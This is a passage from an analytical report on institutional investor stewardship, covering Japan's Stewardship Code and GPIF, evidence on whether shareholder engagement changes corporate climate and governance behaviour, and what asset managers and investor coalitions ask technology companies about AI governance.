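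Opposition has become more common since then. In the year to June 2024, 13.1% of resolutions at the annual meetings of Nikkei 225 companies drew at least 10% of votes against, according to a review by Georgeson, a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes (The Japan Times, 2024).

### Did companies become more valuable?

Shiraishi, Ikeda and colleagues (2019), in *Stewardship Code, Institutional Investors, and Firm Value*, tested codes in 13 countries, including Japan, with data on listed companies in 56 countries from 2005 to 2016. They measured value with Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. If codes make institutions better monitors, q should rise most at companies that institutions own heavily. In simplified form, they estimated

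q = β₁(code × institutional ownership) + β₂(code) + β₃(institutional ownership) + controls

where "code" equals one once a country has a stewardship code and zero before. β₁ was positive. A company's q was about 0.15 higher for each 28 percentage points of institutional ownership once a code was in force, against a median q of 1.28. However, that 0.15 adds β₁ and β₃ together, so it includes whatever institutional ownership was worth before the code, and the code's own contribution is a different number.

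Heavily owned companies with poor investment opportunities also paid out more and held less cash after a code was introduced, which is close to what Japan's government wanted. Research and development spending did not change, so there was no sign that investors had forced companies to think only of the short term. Codes that set out when investors should escalate had a larger effect, and codes that encouraged collective engagement did no better than others. These findings are less encouraging for Japan, because its principles have no escalation rule and its 2025 revision focused on collaboration.

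This is an average over 13 countries, five of which adopted their codes only in 2016, the last year of the data. *Corporate Governance Reform under Abenomics* (Miyajima and Saito, 2019) examined Japan alone and had less favourable results. It found that the Stewardship Code came with more institutional ownership, especially at mid-sized companies, but that this did not lead companies to take more risk or perform better. More risk-taking was the code's original aim, so this is strong evidence against its early success.

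### Paying managers to engage

GPIF is a universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy, including any harm one company does to others. At the end of 2024 it managed about ¥258 trillion, or $1.6 trillion. It owned 6.4% of the Japanese stock market, according to *Universal Owner and Impact of Its Engagement Program* (Shibata and Suzuki, 2026), and nearly all of that was in index funds. GPIF is not allowed to hold shares directly, so outside managers vote and engage with companies on its behalf.

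Those managers had little reason to do it well. In 2020 GPIF paid its passive managers less than 0.01% of the assets they ran. At that rate, the manager of the index fund in the earlier example, whose stake rises by $1 million after an engagement, would receive less than $100 of the gain. In 2018 GPIF began to pay a few managers separately for engagement. The largest was Asset Management One (AM One), which ran about a quarter of GPIF's passive equity portfolio.

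For *Does Paying Passive Managers to Engage Improve ESG Performance?* (2023), Becht, Franks and colleagues obtained AM One's private records. By March 2022, AM One had engaged with 571 companies. It judged its own progress on an eight-step scale, from identifying an issue to completing the engagement, and placed almost 40% of its follow-up engagements on the top two steps. As an outside measure, the researchers used companies' ESG ratings from two index providers, FTSE and MSCI. They looked at companies in the TOPIX 500, an index of large and mid-sized Japanese companies, and compared ratings before and after the programme began for those AM One had engaged and those it had not.

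FTSE ratings rose faster at the engaged companies, and the gap grew over two or three years. The gain on environmental issues was 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and about 0.5 points among companies that had started with low scores. MSCI's ratings hardly moved. The results differ partly because FTSE gives a company zero for anything it does not disclose, and AM One often asked for disclosure. One utility raised the share of FTSE's climate indicators it disclosed from 69% to more than 80% within six months, and its FTSE climate score rose from 3 to 5. Its MSCI climate score fell from 6.9 to 5.7 over about three years. Paying a passive manager evidently produced more engagement and more published information, but the ratings do not show whether companies also polluted less or treated workers better.

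### GPIF's own study

Since 2017, GPIF has required its equity managers to submit records of their engagements. GPIF's *Evaluation Project on the effects of engagement* (2024) used 26,792 of these records, from 21 funds, up to December 2022. For each topic discussed, it matched engaged companies to similar companies that had not been engaged, then compared how the two groups changed.

After discussions about climate change, companies were 8 percentage points more likely than their matches to have a target for cutting emissions, and their price-to-book ratio, which compares market value with net assets, was 0.11 higher. After discussions about the board, companies had 0.15 more independent directors on average and a market value about 6% higher. Discussions about cross-shareholdings led to a small relative fall in those holdings. Shibata and Suzuki reach similar conclusions, but their paper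 is not an independent check because it uses the same records and both of them also worked on GPIF's study.

The results on emissions targets and directors are believable, since investors asked for these things. The gain in market value is harder to accept, because one additional independent director for every seven companies would have to make all seven worth 6% more. More likely, managers tended to meet companies that were already improving in ways the matching did not capture. The study also tested many subjects against many measures for companies of different sizes, and its summary lists the significant results, some of which would have appeared by chance. GPIF also had an interest in the answer, since it has promoted engagement for a decade, and it presented the findings to the panel revising the code (GPIF, 2024).

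A smaller study by Lin, Kimura and Inoue, which GPIF summarises, gives some support for the environmental results. It covered 2,832 engagements by four asset managers between 2017 and 2020, and found that companies set long-term carbon dioxide targets and cut their emissions after investors raised environmental issues. Companies that had discussed only governance showed no such change.

### How much credit does the code deserve?

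Japan changed several rules at about the same time. The 2015 Corporate Governance Code applies to companies rather than investors. According to Miyajima in *Corporate Governance*, it urged boards to appoint at least two independent outside directors and asked companies to explain shares they held for reasons other than investment. This gave companies a separate reason to make two of the changes investors were requesting. Miyajima and Saito link the increase in outside directors to that code, not to the Stewardship Code.

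In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies on its two main markets to analyse their cost of capital and publish plans to improve their valuations. It put particular pressure on those whose shares traded below book value. The request came too late to affect GPIF's results, which end in 2022, but it probably explains part of the more recent rise in dividends, share buybacks and contested votes. Georgeson also attributed the growing opposition to regulators' guidance on governance and the use of capital.

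The Stewardship Code most clearly changed how domestic institutions without loans to protect voted, and it gave GPIF a standard to hold its managers to. But much of the engagement that followed depended on GPIF's size and its willingness to demand records and pay for the work, which few asset owners elsewhere can match. Without such a client, Japanese index managers would have had the same weak incentives as British ones, even with the code.

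### AI and Japanese companies

None of the code's eight principles mentions AI. The guidance lets investors decide which risks to monitor at each company, so a signatory could raise AI under Principle 3 or 4. GPIF sorted its engagements into 38 subjects, none of which was AI, although those records stop just after the release of ChatGPT. AM One's list of 20 topics came closest, with "digital transformation". More recently, GPIF prioritized capital costs and share prices, sustainability disclosure and governance, according to Eco-Business' *Japan pension fund GPIF urges stronger stewardship to boost long-term returns*.

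The Japanese code is also narrower than the British one, because it is mainly for institutions that invest in Japanese listed shares. A Japanese asset manager's vote at Alphabet or Microsoft falls outside its main scope.

The most important Japanese company for this purpose is SoftBank Group, a Tokyo-listed investment company that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and controls the chip designer Arm. Signatories own SoftBank shares and can ask its board how it uses its influence over OpenAI. But SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, owns roughly 30% of the company, so opponents would need about 71% of the other votes to defeat him. Even a board that agreed with its investors would have to persuade OpenAI. Signatories could talk more directly to the telecoms companies NTT and SoftBank Corp., which develop their own language models, but those models are well behind the leading American and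 Chinese systems.

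## Does shareholder engagement change what companies do?

Companies often do part of what their shareholders ask. Usually they publish information or set a target, and some would have done so anyway. The evidence that engagement makes companies accept large costs is thin and contradictory. Outside Japan, most research concerns corporate governance and climate change, because investors have pressed companies on those subjects for long enough to leave records.

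### What investors count as a success

The best-known study, Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Active ownership* (2015), used the private records of one large asset manager that had engaged with US companies between 1999 and 2009. According to an early draft, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012), the manager logged each contact either as "raising awareness", when it warned a company about an issue, or as a "request for change". When the company improved, the manager logged a "milestone".

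The sample contained 2,152 sequences of engagement with 613 companies. Karakaş (2015), in a summary also titled *Active Ownership*, reports that 18% succeeded, usually after two or three contacts. Governance requests succeeded 24% of the time, and environmental and social requests 13%. Over the year after the first contact, shares in companies that agreed returned 7.1% more than shares in companies of similar size. Failed engagements had no effect on the share price.

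The changes may have made these companies more valuable, but companies may also agree to changes more readily when business is improving. The manager also assessed its own success. In one example from the draft, it contacted a technology company three times about the environment and logged a milestone when the company announced a recycling plan. Greenpeace had been making public demands of the company before the manager first contacted it.

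Investors seem to succeed more often when they engage companies together, particularly when one of them leads. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026), in *Coordinated Engagements*, studied 31 projects run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network. Of 1,077 engagements with a recorded outcome, 52.7% succeeded. The success rate was 72.6% in projects with a lead investor and 32.8% in projects where all investors had equal responsibility. After controls for the type of company and the make-up of the group, having a lead investor still added 23 to 31 percentage points to the success rate.

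PRI staff decided which projects had leaders, so investors could not volunteer to lead only the easy ones. But no project had a leader before 2010, and almost every new one did after mid-2012, so part of the difference between projects with and without leaders may come from companies becoming more willing to agree over time. The scoring was also generous, since many projects counted any rise in a company's score as a success. One project, on corporate climate lobbying, succeeded with every company, which the researchers attribute to worldwide support for a limit on warming.

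The study found that investors attracted more client money after taking part in successful engagements, and those with experience leading engagements attracted even more. A manager may therefore recover some of the cost of engagement through new business, which could ease the collective-action problem.

Success rates from different investors are not comparable. Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) reports that Norway's sovereign fund fully or partly achieved 58% of its objectives in recent climate engagements. But 232 of those objectives were to convey the fund's expectations to a company, which an investor can do without the company changing anything. The fund achieved 83% of them.

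### What shareholders gained

In *Returns to Shareholder Activism*, Becht, Franks, Mayer and Rossi (2009) studied the Hermes UK Focus Fund, which bought stakes in underperforming British companies to change them. The fund worked mostly in private and asked for major changes, such as a new chief executive, the sale of a division or larger payouts to shareholders. From 1998 to 2004 it beat the FTSE All-Share index by 4.9 percentage points a year after fees. The researchers attributed most of this to engagement, because share prices rose when companies announced the changes the fund had sought.

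This is good evidence that private pressure can produce large changes, but it comes from a single specialist fund with about 40 investments, and every change the fund sought was meant to raise the share price. A board has more reason to resist a request that would lower profits.

In *ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk*, Hoepner, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) compared companies in more than 1,700 engagements by one large investor with similar companies it had not engaged. After successful engagements, value at risk, an estimate of how much a share could lose in a bad period, fell by 9% of a standard deviation relative to the comparison companies. Environmental engagements had the largest effect, and the companies whose risk fell most also had fewer environmental incidents. However, the average effect is small, and a company that was already becoming safer would also have been more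 likely to agree to the investor's request.

### The selection problem

Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies will set an emissions target this year whatever their shareholders say. An investor who knows the industry contacts 25 companies, including 15 of those 20, and records a success rate of 60%. Only five of the 75 companies it did not contact set a target, or about 7%. The difference between the two rates makes the investor's engagement appear to have had a large effect, even though it had none.

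An investor can produce this pattern in good faith, since it makes little sense for a stewardship team to spend time on a board that will not listen. The companies in the PRI projects already had better environmental, social and governance ratings than their peers. The Norwegian fund achieved 67% of its objectives at companies it scored highly on climate management and 42% at those it gave low scores.

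Companies also respond to new laws, customers, competitors and other investors. Net-zero targets, which commit a company to cut nearly all its greenhouse gas emissions and offset the rest, spread quickly. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, science-based targets of this kind covered 57% of its portfolio companies' emissions in 2022 and 76% by July 2025. Any investor who asked companies for such a target in that period would have seen some of them set one, even if the request had no effect.

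*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that funds calling themselves socially responsible owned companies that polluted less and had safer workplaces. But companies did not behave better when these funds owned more of their shares, even when the extra money arrived for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. The funds were selecting better-behaved companies rather than improving them, which the researchers called "impact washing". The funds rarely used shareholder proposals, so the study is stronger evidence that passive ownership doesn't change companies' behavior than that determined engagement doesn't.

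A matched comparison group, like the one in the Japanese pension fund's study, solves part of the problem. A new law or a fall in the price of solar panels should affect engaged companies and their matches about equally, so it should explain little of any difference between them. But matching does not remove differences that the researchers cannot observe, such as whether a chief executive had already decided to act.

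### Norway's 59 companies

The results of the Norwegian fund's study of its own climate work depend heavily on the comparison group. The fund chose companies mainly by how much they contributed to its portfolio's emissions rather than how receptive they seemed, which makes selection bias less likely. From the 252 companies in its net-zero dialogues, it kept the 59 that had no credible net-zero target when the dialogue began and for which it had enough data. It checked which had adopted a target by May 2025.

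One comparison group consisted of companies matched by country, industry, size and emissions. The other came from just below the cut-off for engagement. The engagement list covered the companies responsible for 70% of the portfolio's emissions, and the fund took this second group from those responsible for the next 7.5%. It counted the second group from three different dates. The fund published the results as percentages, and the numbers of companies in brackets are calculated from them.

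| Group | Companies | Counted from | Adopted a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged by the fund | 59 | Start of each dialogue, October 2021 to mid-2024 | 17% (10) |
| Matched peers | 59 | Same date as the engaged company | 7% (4) |
| High emitters below the cut-off | 55 | October 2021 | 16% (9) |
| High emitters below the cut-off | 48 | January 2023 | 4% (2) |
| High emitters below the cut-off | 46 | April 2023 | 2% (1) |

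Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* charts these figures and concludes that the difference "held across control groups". The engaged companies are ahead of every control group, but the gap ranges from 15 percentage points to less than one. They lead the high emitters counted from October 2021 by about half a point, which is less than the 1.7 points that a single engaged company accounts for.

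The last three rows describe the same set of companies. Seven of the original 55 adopted a target before January 2023, and a later starting date leaves them out. None of the starting dates makes the comparison quite fair. Counting from October 2021 gives the high emitters about 43 months to act, while the engaged companies had an average of 26. Counting from April 2023 gives the high emitters a similar amount of time but skips the period when most of them acted. Of the 59 engaged companies, 26 entered their dialogues before 2023, so they could have adopted a target during at least part of that period.

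The matched peers avoid this problem because each was counted over the same months as its partner. On this best estimate, ten of the 59 engaged companies set a target, compared with four of the matched peers. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide about 15% of the time. Pressure from Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition, may also explain some of the gap, since it was engaging 17% of the engaged companies and 7% of the matched peers. The fund may have persuaded about six companies to set a target, but it is also possible that it persuaded none.

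The fund's example of a North American steel producer shows why matching doesn't settle whether the fund's engagement caused a change. The company already had some emissions targets, and the fund had been talking to it for several years. In September 2023 the fund asked for a net-zero commitment and a meeting. Days before the meeting, the company announced a net-zero target, new interim targets and a detailed transition plan. A steelmaker is unlikely to have prepared all that in two months. The earlier talks may have helped, or the company may have been responding to someone else.

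### A letter sent at random

An experiment can remove the selection problem. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) worked with a provider of stock market indices designed to exclude companies without a science-based climate target. They randomly selected 300 companies from 1,227 that had no such target, and the provider's chief executive wrote to their board chairs to remind them of the exclusion rule. Any later difference between these companies and the rest, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the letter.

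An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024), reported that 21.0% of the companies that received the letter had committed to a target after one year, compared with 15.7% of the others. After two years the difference was 6.4 percentage points. Because roughly one company in six committed within a year without a letter, a raw success rate is a poor measure of the letter's effect.

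Kölbel and Heeb also found that the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. This would be strong evidence that a cheap intervention can produce a costly change, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. A difference of 6.4 percentage points among 300 companies means about 19 more companies set targets. Even if all 19 had stopped emitting, the average company's emissions would have fallen by only about 6%. For the letter to have caused an 18% reduction, many companies that it did not prompt to set targets must also have cut their emissions or changed how they reported them.

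The letter differed from ordinary engagement because a published rule set out the consequence for a company that did nothing. The money directly at stake was modest. According to Heeb and Kölbel (2025), exchange-traded funds tracking the indices were worth about $100 million, while institutional investors with more than $1 trillion in assets licensed the indices.

### Disclosure, governance and costly changes

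Requests for disclosure seem to succeed most often. Among the requests the Norwegian fund could judge, about two-thirds of those for disclosure had fully or partly succeeded, compared with just over a third of those for a policy or target. The fund considered it too early to judge 62% of its disclosure requests and 40% of its requests for a policy or target. When these are included, the success rates were 26% and 22%.

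BlackRock's engagements followed a similar pattern. In *Climate Risk Engagements*, Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2026) compared changes at companies that BlackRock engaged on climate in 2020 or 2021 with changes at companies it had not engaged. The likelihood of answering the questionnaire from CDP, a voluntary climate reporting platform, rose by 20 percentage points more at engaged companies. The likelihood of committing to a science-based target rose by only 4.4 points more.

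*Active ownership* gives the clearest figure for governance requests, a 24% success rate. That category covered executive pay and board structure, but also requests for sustainability reports, which are really about disclosure. None of these studies gives a separate success rate for requests about process, such as making a board committee responsible for a particular risk. In Japan, there was a small rise in independent directors at companies where the public pension fund's managers had raised the subject.

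Nobody has a reliable success rate for costly changes to a business. *Active ownership* reports a 13% success rate for environmental and social requests, but that figure combines expensive requests with cheap ones. Companies' actual emissions are a better measure than their targets for 2050, because a chief executive can announce a target now and leave most of the expense to a successor. After BlackRock's engagements, emissions per dollar of sales fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but total emissions did not fall.

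Derrien and colleagues tested whether BlackRock's climate engagement explains the changes they found. Their results hold when they leave out companies engaged by Vanguard, State Street or Climate Action 100+, and companies that BlackRock engaged on social issues showed no change in their climate policies. But BlackRock picked the companies, often because they were heavy emitters that expected tighter regulation, so some might have changed anyway. The study also follows companies for three years at most, and a power company may need longer than that to replace its plants.

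BlackRock escalated when companies took no action, engaging them again and giving their directors less support. But its climate engagements peaked in 2022 and then declined amid a political backlash, and other investors may also be easing off. In May 2026, Reuters covered an environmental group's report that said the Norwegian fund was pulling back from active engagement on climate change.

### Climate Action 100+

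Climate Action 100+ was the largest attempt to make companies accept costly changes through engagement. It started in December 2017 with 225 investors, and by 2023 it had more than 700, with a reported $68 trillion in assets (including some double counting). Members promised to press the biggest corporate emitters for board oversight of climate risk, better disclosure and targets in line with the Paris Agreement. Each company had its own group of lead and supporting investors. In 2023 the coalition added actual emissions cuts to its goals.

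The way the coalition chose companies created a useful test of its influence. It took the first 100 from a ranking of emissions, whether or not they seemed likely to cooperate. Six months later, members used their judgement to add 61 more, partly based on their importance to the energy transition. Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, compared both groups with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the coalition began.

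He found no significant effect on climate disclosure or on carbon intensity, measured as emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel. Medium- and long-term targets became more ambitious, mainly at companies that investors had hand-picked, but short-term targets did not change. The share of a company that the coalition's members owned also made no significant difference. One would expect this pattern if members had picked companies that were already likely to set targets.

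Hastreiter's output-based measure is better than the BlackRock study's measure, emissions per dollar of sales, which can fall when prices rise. In 2022, for example, oil companies looked cleaner by the BlackRock study's measure even though their emissions had increased. Hastreiter's test is limited because only 90 of the coalition's companies had the emissions data he needed, so he could have missed a modest effect, and because many of the comparison companies also had coalition members among their shareholders. His employer supplies data to the coalition, so he had no obvious motive to find that it had failed.

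Kevin Chuah of the University of Pennsylvania reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Investor Group on Climate Change, an Australasian investor network, his research shows that engagement can reduce emissions, particularly when combined with strong climate policy. Hastreiter objects that a 2025 version of this work did not examine how the coalition chose its companies, used comparison companies that may have faced different problems, and relied on a financial measure of intensity. These objections are serious, and Hastreiter's result is more credible. The coalition says that companies under long-term pressure from several investors are "advancing faster on emissions goals" (Climate Action 100+, 2026). Even if they are, the pressure may not have affected their emissions.

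The coalition has since lost some of its largest members. In February 2024 the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international business. Republicans in the US House of Representatives had accused the coalition of acting as a "climate cartel". It still had more than 600 members in July 2025.

### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a small, new investment firm, went much further than dialogue in December 2020, when it began a campaign to replace four directors of ExxonMobil, the largest US oil company. The firm owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, worth roughly $40 million. Exxon lost more than $22 billion that year, and Engine No. 1 argued that the board lacked experience in energy, had spent too much on poor projects and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil.

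At Exxon's annual meeting in May 2021, shareholders elected three of the campaign's four board candidates. Large public pension funds had backed the campaign early, but the biggest index fund managers decided the result. BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. Exxon had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, so its management could not block their election.

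Engine No. 1 reportedly spent about $12.5 million on its campaign at Exxon. To earn that back on a $40 million stake, it needed the campaign to raise Exxon's share price by almost a third. Few investors would run such a campaign for the returns alone, although the publicity was presumably valuable to a new firm looking for clients.

At first Exxon appeared to change course. In late 2021 it planned to spend $15 billion on lower-emission projects over six years, and in January 2022 it announced a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The pledge left out emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, which are by far the largest part. Exxon's profits recovered strongly as oil prices rose, which removed much of the financial case against its strategy. In October 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion, four times what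 it had planned in 2021 to spend on lower-emission projects.

Exxon also became more hostile to shareholders who raised the subject. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a proposal asking for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case until a judge dismissed it. CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, responded by voting against the whole board, but shareholders re-elected every director. In 2025, Engine No. 1 joined Chevron and the turbine maker GE Vernova to develop gas-fired power plants for data centres.

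Nobody can say what Exxon would have done without the new directors, because a single company has no comparison group. The directors may have made it more disciplined about spending, which was also one of Engine No. 1's aims. But the campaign did not turn Exxon away from oil and gas. In December 2025 the company cut its planned low-carbon spending for 2025 to 2030 by about a third, to $20 billion, and it expected to produce more oil and gas in 2030 than it did when the directors were elected.

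## What do large asset managers ask of companies on AI?

Asset managers with published views on AI mostly want companies to have a board that understands the technology, public principles for using it and some way of checking for harm to people. British and European investors have set out these requests in the most detail. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, sees AI as shaping companies' strategy but has not made it an engagement priority. Some technology companies published AI principles after the main joint investor campaign contacted them, but most of the largest US technology companies have declined to talk to it. The campaign's requests do not cover severe risks, such as a developer losing control of its own systems.

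### L&G, Railpen and Federated Hermes

L&G, one of Britain's largest asset managers, published its expectations of companies on AI in October 2023. It asks each company to make a named director or board committee responsible for AI and to train the board on AI risks at least once a year. It also expects companies to tell customers when a service uses AI and to give people a way to seek redress if it harms them. Companies should assess the safety of their products, including the effects on human rights, and identify their high-risk systems. L&G suggests they consider bringing in outside assessors for those systems. These details come from *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), which reprints several investors' policies and was published by Majority Action, a US campaign group that files its own shareholder proposals.

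L&G wants the board and relevant staff to be able to describe an AI system's "inputs, processes and outputs". A bank with a simple credit-scoring model can do this. Developers of large language models can describe the inputs and outputs, but researchers still cannot fully explain how the models get from one to the other, so Alphabet and Microsoft would not meet a strict reading of the request.

Railpen, which runs the pension scheme for British railway workers, expects companies that develop or use AI to take responsibility for the social and environmental effects, in proportion to their exposure. If there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and the company's governance is also inadequate, Railpen will consider voting against the responsible director. It will also consider supporting shareholder proposals on subjects such as AI reporting, board oversight, misinformation and jobs. The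 policy does not commit it to do either. However, Railpen takes harm to society into account, whereas some American funds consider only harm to shareholders.

Federated Hermes rates companies on what it calls "Responsible AI Maturity" and uses the rating to decide what to raise with them. In its fund for small and mid-sized companies, it concentrates on application software, the programs that businesses and consumers use, often with another company's AI model underneath. It argues that these companies shape how people encounter AI, and that smaller companies give investors better access to their managers. Both points are reasonable, but the strategy leaves out the companies that train the most capable models. (Federated Hermes also owns EOS, a separate service that engages with companies on behalf of other institutions.)

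### American pension funds

San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds want companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI and keep their knowledge of it up to date. San Francisco's fund generally won't base a vote on AI oversight unless something has gone wrong, and it may vote against the directors responsible if poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. When shareholders have been harmed, Vermont's fund decides case by case how to vote.

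Florida's State Board of Administration, which manages $257 billion, has a stricter rule, according to a 2025 article on Pension Policy International's website. It may oppose the directors responsible for AI if they fail to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and build expertise on the board. It also supports "reasonable" disclosure proposals.

Whether a voting rule applies before losses occur matters more for AI than for most subjects. A rule that applies only after losses may work well enough for a biased hiring tool, because the company can fix the tool and other boards can learn from the mistake, but it cannot prevent a first catastrophic failure. Among the voting rules described here, only Florida's allows a vote against directors for poor preparation alone.

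Other American funds have mainly been gathering information. Majority Action reports that CalSTRS, California's pension fund for teachers, talked to 18 companies in 2025 about how AI was affecting jobs in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. Connecticut's fund has started a similar effort. Neither programme targets the companies that develop advanced AI.

### BlackRock

BlackRock's *Engagement Priorities Summary for Benchmark Policies* (2026) lists five engagement priorities for its index funds: board quality, strategy and financial resilience, executive pay, climate and natural capital, and companies' impacts on people. AI is not among them. In a separate commentary on strategy, BlackRock (2026) lists AI as one of several "mega forces" that companies face, along with geopolitical fragmentation and the low-carbon transition. AI can therefore come up in a meeting about strategy.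 BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports 2,642 engagements in the year to June 2026, of which 2,292 covered strategy. The figures include no separate count for AI.

These meetings differ from what most investors mean by engagement. BlackRock states that it "does not view engagements as a mechanism to affect change" and uses them to understand companies and decide how to vote. It has a legal reason to be careful, since trying to influence control of a company would bring heavier disclosure duties. US regulators issued new guidance on this in February 2025.

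BlackRock's votes are therefore the clearest sign of its position, and it has almost always voted against shareholder proposals on social or environmental issues. In the year to June 2026 it backed one of 318 such proposals, compared with 87 of 664 on governance. It may have voted on more than ten AI proposals that year, since the number at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone reached double digits in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). BlackRock supported at most one of those it classed as social or environmental. Its most common reason for opposing social or environmental proposals was that the company already had a process for dealing with the risk.

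| Investor | What it asks on AI | How it follows up |
|---|---|---|
| L&G | A named director or committee, yearly board training, safety and human rights assessments, outside checks on high-risk systems | Published these expectations separately from its voting policy |
| Railpen | Board accountability, risk management and transparency, in proportion to exposure | May vote against a director after serious social harm and poor governance |
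| Federated Hermes (small and mid-sized companies) | Ethical governance, safety in high-risk uses, explainability, energy efficiency, retraining for workers | Rates each company and raises its weak points |
| San Francisco and Vermont pension funds | Disclosure of the board's role, informed directors, attention to ethics | May vote against directors after material harm to shareholders |
| Florida State Board of Administration | Risk guidelines, board expertise, reasonable disclosure | May vote against directors who have not provided them |
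| BlackRock | No separate AI priority, may discuss AI as part of strategy | Votes against directors mainly over independence, pay, board composition and workload |

Fidelity International has taken a different route and co-leads the coalition on ethical AI described below.

### Are European investors ahead?

Majority Action ranks investors by region and type, with British and European investors first, US public pension funds next, and the largest US asset managers, which it calls "noticeably silent", last. It gives three reasons for the gap: European law defines investors' duties to their clients more broadly, the EU's AI Act has made AI governance a legal compliance issue, and American investors face political attacks for considering environmental and social issues. It expects new state laws on AI to give American investors a stronger basis for raising the subject.

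Europe's lead over the United States is less certain than the ranking suggests. Majority Action quoted the policies of investors it regarded as "first movers" and acknowledged that this was not a comprehensive survey. Its only systematic finding covers the United States, where it says none of the 25 largest asset managers or 25 largest public pension funds explicitly mentions AI in its voting policy. It made no similar count in Europe. Comparing Europe's most active investors with America's largest would make Europe look better even if typical investors in both places did the same amount.

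The finding about pension funds also appears to be wrong. Florida's fund is one of the largest in the country, and the article describing its AI voting rule came out the year before Majority Action's brief. The finding about asset managers, a group that includes Vanguard and State Street, may still be correct. But a claim that 25 policies all omit something is easy to get wrong, and the apparent mistake about Florida is a reason to trust this one less.

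Even so, the general picture is plausible. Most of the members on the ethical AI coalition's published list are European. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are not on the list, though neither are L&G, Railpen and Federated Hermes.

### The ethical AI coalition

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI lets investors approach technology companies together. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, set it up in 2022. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that the coalition began outreach with 32 investors and a single request, that 44 technology companies publish principles for ethical AI. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion under management, and 14 civil society groups. Fidelity International, Amundi, Candriam and Boston Common lead the investor group,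 which also includes Schroders and HSBC Asset Management.

Since 2024 the coalition has asked companies for four things:

- principles that guide how they develop, use or buy AI
- strong governance and oversight of AI
- an account of how they put the principles into practice in particular products
- impact assessments, especially on human rights and for high-risk uses

The list of questions members use in meetings is more demanding. It suggests that the body overseeing AI should be able to veto or change products. It also calls for evidence of effective red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, with outside experts if possible.

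By its own count, the coalition received responses from 52 of the 76 companies it contacted (68%), and 31 agreed to a meeting. The number of meetings is the better measure, because a response could be a bare acknowledgement. Among the large US cloud companies, Alphabet and Amazon did no more than acknowledge the coalition, and only Microsoft went further, sharing detailed information and giving investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. The coalition lists Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank as not responding. Telecoms operators were much more willing to engage, and 15 of the 20 discussed their AI practices with investors. The list of companies does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which had listed shares when the coalition drew it up.

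The coalition's main claim to success is that 19 of the original 44 companies published their first AI principles within a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or hastened the decision, which is better evidence than most engagement campaigns have. But ChatGPT was released two months after the outreach began and gave every technology company a reason to say something about AI. The alliance reports a correlation between investor contact and publishing principles, but it gives no publication rate for similar companies that investors did not contact, so the selection problem in the climate studies applies here too.

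Progress has since slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that only nine of the 200 companies it tracks published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before. In all, 77 of the 200 had them. Six of the nine were on the coalition's contact list, compared with the three or four expected by chance, but two of those six, Analog Devices and MTN, had never replied to the investors. These are too few companies to show much about whether the coalition's outreach made a difference.

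Investors have had less success when asking companies for more than principles. None of the 200 companies showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI. Microsoft came closest, by commissioning an assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. Climate engagement was similar, in that investors had more success getting companies to disclose information than getting them to change how they work.

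The coalition has partly drawn the same lesson. It now recommends that investors escalate by seeking formal talks with boards, naming companies that do not respond and filing shareholder proposals. It has already named such companies in its own report.

### SHARE's briefing

SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that engages with companies on behalf of investors, belongs to the coalition and also works on its own. Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, set out ten issues that SHARE thinks investors should raise:

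- oversight by the board and management
- management of AI risks
- alignment with international and national standards
- internal and external audits
- reviews that involve human rights and environmental experts
- human rights checks
- ways for outsiders to report harm or seek redress
- standards for AI suppliers
- public reporting
- lobbying on AI regulation

The last issue is a useful addition because a company can publish good principles while lobbying against laws that would make them binding. Audits are also useful because an outside shareholder has no other way to tell whether a company follows its principles.

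SHARE reports several results from private engagement. Open Text, a Canadian software company, changed its audit committee's charter to include oversight of AI risks. Lightspeed, which sells payment and sales software, made similar changes to its board documents. Open Text and Kinaxis, another software company, strengthened their human rights policies to cover AI. Cognizant, an American IT services company, strengthened its commitment to run its AI systems in line with its existing human rights policy.

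Makinde and Lee say that SHARE's engagement "resulted in" the stronger human rights policies at Open Text and Kinaxis. They appropriately claim only that it "contributed" to the other changes. A charter amendment is easy for a company to make, but it could be useful later because it makes particular directors answerable if something goes wrong. However, none of these companies is a leading developer of advanced AI. SHARE filed a shareholder proposal at Alphabet, which is a leading developer, for a human rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising, but the proposal failed.

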